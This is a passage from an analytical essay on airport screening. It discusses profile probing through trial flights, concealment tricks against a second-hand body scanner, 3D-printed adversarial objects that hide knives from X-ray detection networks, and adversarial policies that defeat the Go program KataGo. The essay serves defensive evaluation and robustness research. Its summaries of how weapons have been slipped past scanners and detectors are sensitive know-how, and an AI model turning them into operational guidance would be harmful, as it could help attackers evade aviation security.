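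The example assumes that he gives up if the trial flight goes badly. If he were willing to attack with a 15% chance, his overall chance would stay at 41%. The example also assumes that he works alone. If he had one accomplice, and the profile's results for the two were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them was not flagged. The pair would succeed about 51% of the time, more often than without the trial flight.

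Martonosi and Barnett say that similar examples exist for groups, and they question Chakrabarti and Strauss's assumption that a group can keep trying new members, each with an independent chance of escaping notice. If the intelligence services know that the members are connected, a flag on one makes a flag on the next more likely. In the extreme case where the system gives all of them the same rating, extra members add nothing and the figure returns to 32%. Who is right therefore depends on how many people a group can send and how well the authorities have linked them, and neither paper has data on this.

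Both papers nevertheless favour better screening for everyone. Martonosi and Barnett find that if random extra searches are rare, the chance of stopping an armed attacker is roughly p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁), where p₁ is the chance that ordinary screening catches the attacker, p₂ is the chance that the extra search does, and C is the chance that the profile selects the attacker for that search. They guess that p₁ is 20% and that p₂ and C are both 50%. With those values, improving detection by five percentage points in the screening that everyone undergoes, which the extra search includes, raises the overall chance by five points. Making the profile five points more accurate raises it by only one and a half. If the extra search is no better than ordinary screening, the profile makes no difference and attackers gain nothing by probing it.

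Profiles that attackers can manipulate are also useful in other models. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* compares a system without profiling, which sends everyone through a screening device, with two that treat suspected attackers differently. The best version of either does at least as well as no profiling on total cost, inspections of innocent passengers and detection, and the benefit grows as the profile becomes harder to manipulate. It is not very surprising that profiling does no worse, because a planner who can tune the profile can presumably rely on it less when it stops being useful.

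*An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (2010) is more critical of the arrangement CAPPS used, in which staff inspect every suspect by hand and send everyone else through the device. This arrangement beats having no profile only if the profile is good enough relative to the device, and with a very good device it could make things worse. Both models compare profiling with no profiling, so they don't settle whether a profile beats selecting the same number of passengers at random, which was Chakrabarti and Strauss's question.

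Evading a profile may also force attackers to use a less reliable person. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models a contest in which attackers choose which kind of person to recruit and defenders choose which kinds to search. Some recruits are more likely than others to carry out the attack once they are past the checkpoint. The defenders tend to search those more often, and the attackers tend to send the less reliable ones. A group that picks a bomber because he got through on trial flights has a similar problem, since he may not be the member it most trusts to carry out the attack.

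Later US programmes also sorted passengers. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening* describes Secure Flight, which compares names and birth dates with terrorist watchlists, and PreCheck, which gives quicker screening to travellers considered low-risk. An attacker might try to join PreCheck. According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), such a programme can improve security overall even if some attackers get in, but only if the TSA uses the effort it saves to screen everyone else better. ASIS's *RAND* (2011), a trade-press report on an earlier version of this finding, called it theoretical because the government had no such programme yet.

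### A body scanner from eBay

An attacker can learn from trial flights who gets extra attention, but needs to experiment on the scanner itself to learn how to carry a weapon past it. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014) bought one on eBay for *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*. It was a Rapiscan Secure 1000, a type of X-ray scanner that the TSA used on passengers from 2009 to 2013. The seller had acquired it in 2012 at a surplus auction from a US government facility in Europe. It was unused and came with operating and maintenance manuals and detailed schematics, which helped the researchers considerably in working out how it functioned.

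The researchers considered two kinds of attacker. A naive one doesn't change his tactics because of the scanner. The scanner did well against him. Guns, knives and blocks of explosive showed up on the operator's screen, much as they had when Sandia National Laboratories tested a prototype in 1991. An adaptive attacker knows how the scanner works, tries something, looks at the image and tries again. Mowery and colleagues used this approach to get firearms, knives, simulated plastic explosive and detonators past the scanner. Like the invented table, these demonstrations show good results on weapons carried without regard to the machine and very bad results on weapons prepared for it, though they don't measure miss rates.

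When Mowery and colleagues tried a new way to hide an object, it was often visible in the scan at first, and they needed repeated trials to conceal it reliably. They were surprised by how much having the machine helped. An attacker who had read the same documents but had no scanner might well have tried one of those early failures at an airport.

The researchers' unit dated from about 2006, and the TSA used later hardware and software, so they concentrated on weaknesses in the basic design, which they suspected newer versions shared. They worked in a laboratory, using a model torso in place of a person for all but the final scans. US airports have since replaced the Secure 1000 with scanners that use millimetre waves instead of X-rays, so many of the results don't carry over directly. The researchers did not claim that the TSA had been wrong to buy the Secure 1000, and they could not rule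 out that body scanners were the best available compromise.

The Secure 1000 study is good evidence that outsiders can find a machine's weak spot, but weaker evidence for keeping people involved in screening. A TSA officer examined the scanner's images, and the concealment exploited the X-ray technology that produced them. If an object leaves no recognisable trace in the image, an alert officer will miss it just as software would, so this weak spot doesn't support the argument against replacing people. *Carnival Booth* compares computer profiling with random selection, so it doesn't show whether people do better than machines either. Both cases show that an attacker can sometimes learn about a system safely before attacking it.

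The researchers also attacked the scanner's computers. With physical access, they replaced the software on the operator's console with software that could hide contraband from the officer, but they failed to take over the simpler board that controlled the scanner. TechNewsWorld reported at the time that another researcher, Rios, had reviewed three scanners from three manufacturers and found elementary security flaws in all of them.

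### Flights, private machines and armed trials compared

| Way of learning | Cost | Risk of arrest | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless flights | Tickets, time and enough members whom the authorities haven't connected | Low, because a search finds nothing | Who gets the extra search, but not whether a weapon would get through |
| Experiments on a private machine | The machine, a place to run it, test objects and some expertise | None at the checkpoint, though a purchase can attract notice | Which concealments the machine misses, if the airport's version behaves the same way |
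| Carrying a weapon through a live checkpoint | A member, and possibly the whole plot | High | Whether one item got through once |

With the better-tuned profile in Chakrabarti and Strauss's simulation, a group might need around a dozen flights to find a member who isn't selected for extra search. Experimenting on a privately owned scanner takes more skill but can reduce the risk of arrest far more. Suppose these experiments cut the detection rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 5%, while the extra search still caught 75%. Under random selection, an attacker's risk of arrest would fall from 29% to 10.6%, whereas trial flights alone reduce it only to 26%. Doing both would reduce it to 6.4%. These values are invented, but the experiments are likely to help an attacker more than trial flights wherever most passengers get only the ordinary screening.

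A random extra search also keeps some of its value against an attacker who owns the machine, provided it uses a method he hasn't been able to practise against. In the last example, only 2% of passengers get the random search, but it accounts for nearly a quarter of the attacker's remaining risk of being caught.

### What secrecy can protect

The US government kept the CAPPS profile secret, but passengers could still see whether they had been selected. Chakrabarti and Strauss conclude that keeping the rule secret cannot protect a system that reveals who has been picked. They compare this to spammers' false "unsubscribe" links, which people click and thereby confirm that their address is live. The remedy in both cases is to withhold the information the other side is looking for.

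Airports can easily hide the level of screening for checked luggage, since passengers don't see what happens to their bags after check-in. Some bags could go through an ordinary X-ray machine and others through a slower, more detailed CT scanner. Hiding the level of screening at the checkpoint is much harder. Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested a combined metal detector and X-ray scanner in which an officer would discreetly switch on the X-ray for selected passengers. Carelessness can also reveal a passenger's screening level before they travel. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* discusses a news report that the bar code on a boarding pass contained this information in readable form. If the airport made the random choice at the checkpoint, even by rolling dice, the boarding pass couldn't reveal it.

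Secrecy about the Secure 1000 also failed, for another reason. The government had heavily censored the published reports on it, but the physics of X-rays, the manufacturer's patents and some sample images were all public. Outsiders had already used such material to work out several ways of hiding objects from the scanner. Mowery and colleagues tried some of them on the real machine and found that they worked. The censorship had made it harder for the public to judge the scanner, but it had not stopped people who looked for weaknesses from finding them.

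Keeping the machine itself out of attackers' hands may be more effective, as the researchers' own early failures suggest. They thought this could prevent reliable attacks even if everyone knew how the scanner worked. But it requires controlling every copy for as long as the design is in use, and the owners of the Secure 1000 had lost that control. A second unit was on sale on eBay for months after the researchers bought theirs. Jails and courthouses took over some of the scanners that airports gave up, and staff there would have had access. The researchers doubted that stricter rules on purchases would stop a determined attacker.

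Secrecy can hide weaknesses from the defender too. Mowery and colleagues point out that evaluators working for a manufacturer or its customers may have little incentive to find problems, and that physics specialists may overlook software faults. In its 1991 tests, Sandia had noted the need for an extra scanning step that would have closed part of the gap, but the TSA's procedures apparently omitted it. In a statement from UC San Diego, Hovav Shacham, one of the researchers, called for public, independent testing to replace or supplement secret tests. Because publishing results carries a risk, his team told Rapiscan and the Department of Homeland Security about the findings beforehand and left some details out. The scanner was also no longer in use at airports. Testing equipment in current use would need more caution, perhaps with outside testers who report in full only to the operator.

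Screening is predictable partly because its routine can't be kept secret. Aviation-security consultant Philip Baum told Tedeschi, in *The Trouble With Airport Security*, that because everyone knows the airport process, it is fairly easy to plan a way around it. He wanted airports to have a range of technologies, without passengers knowing in advance which they would face. An attacker would then have to own and master several machines instead of one.

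### Can real attackers rehearse?

Some people who attack aircraft have rehearsed, though most may do nothing comparable to what academics with a laboratory and time to spare can do. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 3*, al Qaeda's agents observed US aviation security firsthand and took surveillance flights abroad and within the United States, and what they learned helped the group refine its plan. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite Newsweek reports that Mohamed Atta and other hijackers had taken the same flights they later seized.

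Chakrabarti and Strauss conclude that terrorists were already using their method, but the evidence doesn't establish this. According to the 9/11 Commission's *911Report Notes*, CAPPS picked ten of the nineteen hijackers, including nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights, and apparently picked Atta by chance. Martonosi and Barnett, relying on a newspaper report, give six, plus three more whose documents raised questions. If the group had screened its members for low scores, fewer would have been picked. The hijackers had little reason to do this, because being picked at that time affected only a passenger's checked bags. They rehearsed, and they cared about getting through the checks, whether or not they were picked.

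Ahmed Ressam's case shows the uses and limits of casual observation for an attacker. He chose Los Angeles airport as a target for a bomb in 1999 after flying through it and noticing that security seemed lax. He used a false identity to pass one check on the way from Canada. Then, at the ferry port in Washington State, customs officer Diana Dean thought he was behaving oddly, and a search of his car turned up the explosives. He could hardly have prepared for her judgment of how he was acting in the way he could prepare papers for a routine check.

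The objection that attackers can't rehearse is stronger for bags, because attackers can safely test a weapon only on a private machine. Neither the 9/11 evidence nor the Secure 1000 study shows that any terrorist has used one. The eBay purchase shows only that attackers could have bought one model. The amateurs Schneier had in mind would be unlikely to buy one, so for them the average miss rate is still a reasonable guide.

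For a well-funded group, the obstacle is practical and can disappear without the airport's knowledge, for instance when somebody auctions an old machine. Rehearsing on an old machine is useful only for a limited time. A weakness in the physics may persist through several models, but a detection software update might remove one that an attacker had spent months finding. So an operator who knows that a machine has gone missing, or that a model is being sold second-hand, has reason to change that model's software or add a different kind of check before anyone uses what they learned.

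## Objects designed to hide weapons from X-ray detection software

An attacker with a private scanner can experiment until something gets through. If he also has the detection software, or a fair imitation of it, a computer can do most of the searching by calculating the shape of an adversarial object, a physical object that makes the software miss something near it. In 2023, researchers built such objects for luggage and scanned them with a real X-ray machine. Their results are good evidence that weapon-recognition software can have weaknesses that ordinary testing wouldn't reveal, but the experiments used research software and didn't include human screeners.

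### From an image to an alarm

Software that recognises weapons is usually a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the value of every pixel and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a category such as "folding knife", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A further step deletes boxes that duplicate a higher-scoring one. The machine raises an alarm if any remaining box for a banned item scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a knife that scores 0.4 doesn't trigger an alarm.

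The network learns what a knife looks like from thousands of images in which people have marked the knives, rather than from written rules. Its developers measure its errors with a single number, the loss. For each of the network's weights, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

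An attacker can run the same calculation in the other direction, leaving the weights alone and changing what is in the bag:

- training: choose the weights w to make loss(f_w(image), truth) small
- attack: keep w fixed and choose an added object z to make loss(f_w(scan of the bag with z), truth) large

Here f_w is the network, and "truth" is the correct set of boxes. The attack works because the score depends on many small features of the image. Ordinary clutter raises the score through some features and lowers it through others, so the effects partly cancel, whereas an optimised object moves the score in the same direction through most of them. Such an object would hardly ever arise by chance, so even a very large test set of ordinary bags is unlikely to contain one.

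### Why paint doesn't work on X-rays

The best-known adversarial objects were made to fool software that analyzes camera images. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects* describes a toy turtle whose surface texture researchers altered so that a neural network classified it as a rifle from every angle. The researchers cautioned that the TSA's use of X-rays would make it extremely difficult to disguise a bomb this way.

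The physics supports them. If a beam of intensity I₀ passes through a thickness x of some material, the intensity that reaches the sensor is

I = I₀e^(−μx),

where μ depends on the material's density and atomic composition. Suppose one centimetre of a material halves the beam. A coat of paint a tenth of a millimetre thick, made of something similar, would then remove only about 0.7% of it. The pattern that a camera sees all but disappears.

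In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) optimised the object's three-dimensional shape instead, since shape still shows in an X-ray image. Manufacturers keep their image processing secret, so to predict how a change in shape would change the image, the researchers scanned samples of known thickness on a commercial machine and fitted a simple formula to the results. This formula stood in for the scanner during the optimisation. A second algorithm searched for good positions in the bag. The researchers ruled out relying on the object to cover the weapon, partly because nobody can control the angle at which a bag goes through the scanner. The optimisation took about a minute for ten images on one graphics card, so computing power is not much of an obstacle.

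Liu and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector itself, including its weights. In a black-box attack he doesn't, so he optimises the object against his own model and relies on the effect carrying over, or "transferring", to the real detector. They think the black-box attack is more realistic. They also assume the attacker can't test objects repeatedly at the checkpoint because the inspectors wouldn't let him.

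The attacks targeted four research detectors. SSD and Faster R-CNN are general-purpose designs, while DOAM and LIM were developed for X-ray images. The tests used two public image collections. OPIXray has 8,885 images with five kinds of cutting tool, and HiXray has 45,364 images from airport scanners with eight categories of item, including batteries, liquids and laptops. Neither collection has a category for guns or bombs, so the results concern knives, scissors and everyday restricted items.

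### A score that isn't a miss rate

Liu and colleagues report most results as mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of the software's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real items that it finds. A box counts as correct only if it has the right category and matches the item's true position closely enough. If a set of images contains ten knives and the software correctly boxes eight of them but also draws two wrong boxes, precision and recall are both 80%. With a lower confidence threshold, the software usually finds more knives but also draws more wrong boxes, so recall rises and precision falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one category over all thresholds, and mAP is the mean across categories. A perfect detector scores 100%.

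mAP can therefore fall without a rise in the miss rate. If the software calls a folding knife a utility knife, its mAP drops, but the bag still gets searched. Software that found every knife but mislabelled all of them would score 0% without letting a knife through. Extra boxes on harmless objects also lower the score, but they would lead to more searches.

The main version of the attack was designed to make the software give any wrong label. Liu and colleagues also tried a version designed to make it treat the item as background, which is what a smuggler would want. In simulated images from OPIXray, the background version lowered DOAM's mAP less than the main version did, to 38.8% rather than 23.1%, but it caused more missed items (1,632 against 1,274). The test set has 1,776 images, so most of the knives seem to have escaped detection. However, these counts use a strict confidence threshold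 of 0.8, at which the software would probably miss some knives even without an attack.

### Simulated attacks and transfer

The simulated attack worked on all four detectors when it was designed with full knowledge of each one. Their mean average precision (mAP) fell from between 65% and 74% to between 19% and 23% on the OPIXray dataset, and from between 63% and 67% to between 33% and 39% on HiXray. Unoptimised objects of the same kind lowered mAP by only 6 to 12 percentage points on OPIXray, so most of the loss came from the optimisation and not from extra clutter. The attack had little effect on the detection of laptops, probably because they fill so much of the image.

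All four detectors also scored practically 0% on one kind of lighter in HiXray's unaltered images. Their averages of around 65% do not reveal this weakness, and an attacker who knew about it could have exploited it without optimising anything.

In the black-box tests, Liu and colleagues optimised objects against one detector and tried them on the other three. Averaged over all the pairs on OPIXray, mAP fell from about 71% to 39%, compared with 22% when the objects were tested on the detector they were optimised against. About two thirds of the effect therefore carried over to other detectors. But the detectors' similarity made the attack easier, since all four were built on the same underlying image network, pretrained on the same photographs, and then trained on the same X-ray images. A commercial product would probably differ more from an attacker's imitation than these detectors did from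 each other.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. They attacked a network that correctly classified 73% of the small photographs in a standard collection. An attacker with the exact network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the network's design, and built substitutes for both, cut it to 18%. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy fell to 20%. They warn that the example is simple and that results will vary from case to case, but in their experiment keeping the model secret gave surprisingly little protection.

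### Printed objects in a real scanner

For the physical tests, Liu and colleagues printed 16 objects, put them in boxes with everyday belongings and scanned them on a type of commercial machine common at stations and airports. The machine was a different model from the one they had used to fit their formula. They collected 80 images and ran them through three detectors they had trained themselves. The table gives the mAP with the objects in the best position the algorithm could find, slightly shifted and rotated from that position, and in random positions.

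| Detector | No added objects | Best position | Moved slightly | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4% | 33.2% | 51.0% | 76.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 24.7% | 57.4% | 75.6% |
| LIM | 96.2% | 29.5% | 51.4% | 77.3% |

The objects clearly work outside a simulation, but their effect depends on their position. Moving them slightly removed between about a third and almost half of the effect, and placing them randomly removed nearly three quarters. Some of the remaining effect may have come from clutter alone, since Liu and colleagues report no physical test with unoptimised objects. A real bag gets carried, tipped over and pushed along a belt between packing and scanning, which can shift the objects. The search for positions also starts from an X-ray image of the bag, which an attacker wouldn't normally have.

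The most quoted result comes from XAD, the team's public collection. The researchers arranged and scanned 210 sets of items, then scanned each again with one, two, three and four of the objects added. DOAM's mAP fell from 91.7% to 73.0%, 50.1%, 30.8% and 27.5%. Scissors were the hardest to hide and still scored 53.6% with four objects added, while utility knives dropped from 98.8% to 6.0%. An attacker would choose the utility knife, so the fall in the average understates the problem for that item.

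### The missing tests

In the *X-Adv* experiments, Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner with their own Faster R-CNN detector, because the scanner's maker treated its detection software as a business secret. The experiments therefore don't show how any certified product would have performed, although *X-Adv* mentions a commercial inspection system in its summary and says in its ethics statement that even commercial systems can be deceived.

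The tests also used flat images. To fool software that reads CT scans, an object would have to work in a three-dimensional reconstruction, where neighbouring items don't overlap as they do in a single projection. That should make the attack harder, but how much harder is unknown. An attacker would also have to repeat the optimisation with a model of the CT scanner.

The lack of tests on human screeners is the most important gap for the case against full automation, which requires that people don't share the machine's weakness. They probably don't, because the objects leave much of the weapon visible, and an officer who knows what a knife looks like has no obvious reason to overlook it because of something odd beside it. The odd object might even attract attention. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by showing the XAD images to trained screeners.

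Liu and colleagues wrote that a real attacker would still struggle because human inspectors help check luggage, and they advised airports to keep those inspectors. But under alarm-only viewing, no officer would see a bag if the objects had hidden its contents from the software. The researchers also reported their results to two X-ray inspection companies and one airport user. Unlike the team that bought the body scanner, they released their code publicly, which helps defenders test their own software but also helps attackers copy the method.

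### Defences, and what has happened since 2023

The simplest defence the team tried was to add random coloured patches to the training images so that the network learns to ignore them. This raised DOAM's mAP under simulated attack from 23.1% to 46.7%, with almost no loss on ordinary images. Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attacked images to the training set, did better. It raised the SSD detector's mAP under attack from 19.2% to 53.5%.

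With printed objects, a detector given adversarial training scored 59%, compared with 33% for an undefended one. The recovery was very uneven, with scores of 89% for scissors and only 18% for utility knives. The test objects were new to the detector but were made by the same method as the training objects, so the result doesn't show whether retraining removes a weakness or leads attackers to look for another. The Go programs in the next section provide better evidence on that question.

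The researchers also trained a separate classifier to recognise images containing adversarial objects. It was right only 57% to 77% of the time, and they concluded that it had failed to generalise. That conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the classifier rated an attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary one in at least 96% of comparisons. When a classifier ranks images this well but has poor accuracy, its cut-off is usually in the wrong place, and an operator could choose a better one using only harmless bags. A harder test would let the attacker optimise against the classifier too.

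These figures are dated, and SSD and Faster R-CNN were already old designs in 2023. There seems to be little later public work on attacks against baggage software. In 2026, *CRaFT-XDet*, which presents a newer X-ray detector, still cited the 2023 experiments as its evidence that leading detectors are vulnerable to such objects. Defence research has advanced mainly for ordinary cameras. *PBCAT* (2025) describes a way to train detectors against physical attacks, including kinds they haven't seen, using about as much computation as normal training. Its tests use photographs, many of them of people. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of printed pattern and includes attackers who adapt to the defence, but it doesn't test X-ray images either.

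For luggage, researchers have paid more attention to ordinary concealment. *STING-BEE* (2025) uses X-ray images with written descriptions, one of which describes a power bank covered by other belongings, with cables added as a distraction. Training on such images should help software detect items hidden by careful packing. It is much less likely to help with objects optimised to evade the software, for the same reason that ordinary tests don't reveal such objects.

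### Would anybody bother?

Although their own digital attacks succeeded, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker needs a lot of knowledge, many of the proposed ways of delivering the attack are infeasible, and cheaper methods often work better. In *Evasion Attacks*, a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories for the Department of Homeland Security, Farrell likewise starts from what an attacker must have, including access. In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, Wendt, another Sandia researcher, saw little evidence that anyone was openly exploiting such weaknesses, though he expected it to become common soon.

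The RAND study considered an enemy hiding a valuable asset from aircraft and other sensors, with people reviewing only the positive detections. Alarm-only viewing works the same way, but the scenario otherwise differs from a checkpoint. Somebody hiding a vehicle from a drone doesn't control when, from where or in what light the camera will see it, whereas a passenger packs his own bag in private and hands it over to be scanned at close range in a fixed machine. He does have to keep everything in position on the way to the scanner, and the results for random placement suggest that this is a serious difficulty.

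A smuggler can also hide a weapon with clutter or an awkward angle, which is easier, and may well see no reason to print an adversarial object. Human screeners have trouble with clutter and awkward angles too, so if smugglers relied on these methods, less would be lost by replacing the screeners with software. Adversarial objects would be a stronger reason to keep people looking at images, because they probably fool only the software, but they are the less likely threat, at least from anyone without technical help.

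The defences in the RAND study have drawbacks. One is to train several models, keep some in reserve, and switch if an attacker seems to have stolen the one in use. But each model then learns from only part of the data, which the researchers found generally does more harm than good. They are more hopeful about combining different kinds of sensor, since an object optimised against one may not affect another. They add that the time needed to notice an attack depends on luck and on how often somebody makes spot checks.

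### Measuring materials instead of learning appearances

Kak worried about clever one-off threats and proposed a different remedy. He wanted baggage software to give more weight to physical measurements, because an explosive's composition makes it dangerous. A scanner that uses two X-ray energies can estimate a material's density and its effective atomic number, a single value that summarises the elements in it. Kak argued that a detector based on these measurements would probably be more robust than one that only learns from data.

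An adversarial object changes the pattern from which a network calculates its score, but it doesn't change the density of whatever lies beside it. To defeat a density measurement, an attacker has to alter the explosive or spoil the measurement, and the gradients used to design adversarial objects don't help with altering the explosive.

Kak didn't test the two approaches against each other. To show that networks fail on unfamiliar images, he ran three well-known networks on twelve bicycle pictures from the web. They made some errors on six bicycles in the street and many more on six in unusual settings, such as hanging on a wall. One network labelled the unusual six as a whistle, a turnstile, two unicycles and two tricycles. The results illustrate his point, but he chose the pictures himself and none was an X-ray image.

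His argument also applies better to explosives than to the knives in the 2023 experiments. Density and atomic number can't distinguish a knife from a spoon made of the same steel, so software has to recognise most weapons by shape. A list of dangerous materials can also be incomplete. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) criticises the CT methods of the time for relying on predefined material signatures, which adapt poorly to new threats. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is more optimistic in *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications*, which describes a version that can adapt quickly because it needs only a statistical description of each new material, although somebody must still know about the material first.

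Physical measurement can have its own weaknesses, as the attack on the second-hand body scanner showed. In a flat X-ray image, the signals from overlapping items also mix, which makes the items' materials harder to identify.

Kak preferred a hybrid that starts from the physics and then uses deep learning, trained on images of simulated bags, for fine adjustment. If the learned part can override a suspicious density reading, an attacker may need to defeat only that part. Letting either part raise an alarm by itself forces the attacker to defeat both, but it also produces more false alarms.

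## A superhuman Go program that loses to one strategy

Liu and colleagues tested only one round of retraining on their weapon detectors, but researchers have run many more rounds on programs that play the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

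In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that tries out continuations before each move. *Beyond the Board* (2024) defines "visits", the measure of search, as the number of moves the program evaluates. More visits make KataGo stronger, and at 4,096 it plays far better than any human.

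### Training against one opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program only against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own side of each game, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, much like someone who owns a commercial detection system without its source code. When the attacking program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random play and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo. As the attacker's win rate rose, they moved to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

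The first attack won on something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass its turn when its network wrongly rated the game as won. The attacking program then passed too, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

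The researchers then repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new attacking program builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

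More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to this ring attack, but no practical amount removes the weakness. The attack won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. Against the original version, it won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. In five positions from games KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

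The attacking program is bad at Go, even though it beats a program that beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level.

People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else, the strongest then available on the server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

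Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a Go program from another team, and other people have used the strategy against several more. The attacking program won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero. A person who understands a weakness may therefore be better at exploiting it in a rival product than the software that found it, so buying scanners from several suppliers may offer less protection.

Go meets all four conditions of the argument against relying on the average. KataGo has a weak spot, outsiders found it, it can be exploited repeatedly, and people don't share it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can fend off these attacks virtually every time. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019 without anyone exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues knew. Years of service without a known failure are therefore weak evidence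 that a system has no such weakness.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried the first repair in December 2022, when he began starting a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attack gradually stopped working, but Tseng and colleagues trained a modified ring attack that beat the version of December 2023. They also trained a different attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. After Wu added positions from both attacks to the training, the modified ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another ring attack, with a larger ring, that won 75% of games against the version of May 2024.

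The second repair took nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacking program, then retrained that program against the repaired KataGo. With moderate search, the repaired versions usually beat every attacker they had trained on. The team tested the last version against the ninth attacker, which it had not trained on, and against two attackers trained outside the series.

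The third repair was a new network design. KataGo's network assesses the board from small neighbouring patches, so it might lose track of a long ring. The researchers trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but it was also vulnerable to ring attacks.

The table shows results from the two studies. The last column gives the total computing used to create the attacking program, including any earlier program it was built on, as a share of the computing used to create its target.

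| Target | Attack | Win rate of the attack | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at ten million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Modified ring | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Modified ring | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
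| After nine rounds | Ninth attack in the series | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | First outside attack | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second outside attack | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The repairs helped, but none removed the weakness. No later attack matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and the two outside attacks on the nine-round version almost stopped working at that setting. The nine attacks differed mainly in the size, position and contents of the ring, and a person who could defeat one of these attacks would almost certainly defeat them all. KataGo had to learn the variants more or less one by one. If baggage software learns the same way, retraining it on one method of concealment may do little to help it detect a slightly different one.

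The repair also made the program weaker overall. With the same amount of search, the nine-round version lost 66% of its games to the KataGo version it started from. Repairing baggage software might similarly cause more false alarms, or more misses on ordinary bags.

### Attack cost as a measure of robustness

Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by how hard it is to find a winning attack, which a win rate doesn't show. Their measure is the least computing needed to train a program that wins a given share of games without using more computing per move than its target. Experiments can only set an upper limit on this amount, because nobody can try every way of training an attack. A successful attack proves that the minimum is no higher than the computing the researchers used. If an attack fails, a better method might still succeed with the same amount or less.

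Dividing the attacker's compute by the target's training compute makes different programs comparable, but the ratio can mislead. The vision transformer's 467% overstates its protection, because the target took very little compute to train and most of the attacker's total came from the original ring attack. Adapting that attack took 409 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by a standard graphics processor), less than the 563 used to train the target.

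For somebody who can start from a published attack, the computing needed to adapt it matters more. Adapting an existing attack took about 1,155 GPU-days against the May 2023 version of KataGo, 1,098 against the December 2023 version and 293 against the May 2024 version. The last figure is under 1% of the computing used to train that version of KataGo. The researchers suspect that a slow training schedule and bad luck inflated the second figure, so the drop may be partly accidental. Still, there is no sign that a year of repairs increased the computing needed for the next attack.

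An airport could similarly give testers a machine and record how much time and money they need to find a way to pack a prohibited item that gets it through at least half the time. The airport would learn more about informed attackers from this than from an average detection rate, though this result too would be only an upper limit on what an attacker would need.

### What carries over to bags

Computing is the natural measure of an attacker's effort in Go because it was the only limit on how many games the attacking program could play. The program got a clear result from each game and learned something even when it lost. Pelrine could also fail many times, which a smuggler can't do at a live checkpoint. He needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the ring attacks on the December 2023 version, though only three for the larger ring. He never reproduced the gift attack at 256 visits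 or more.

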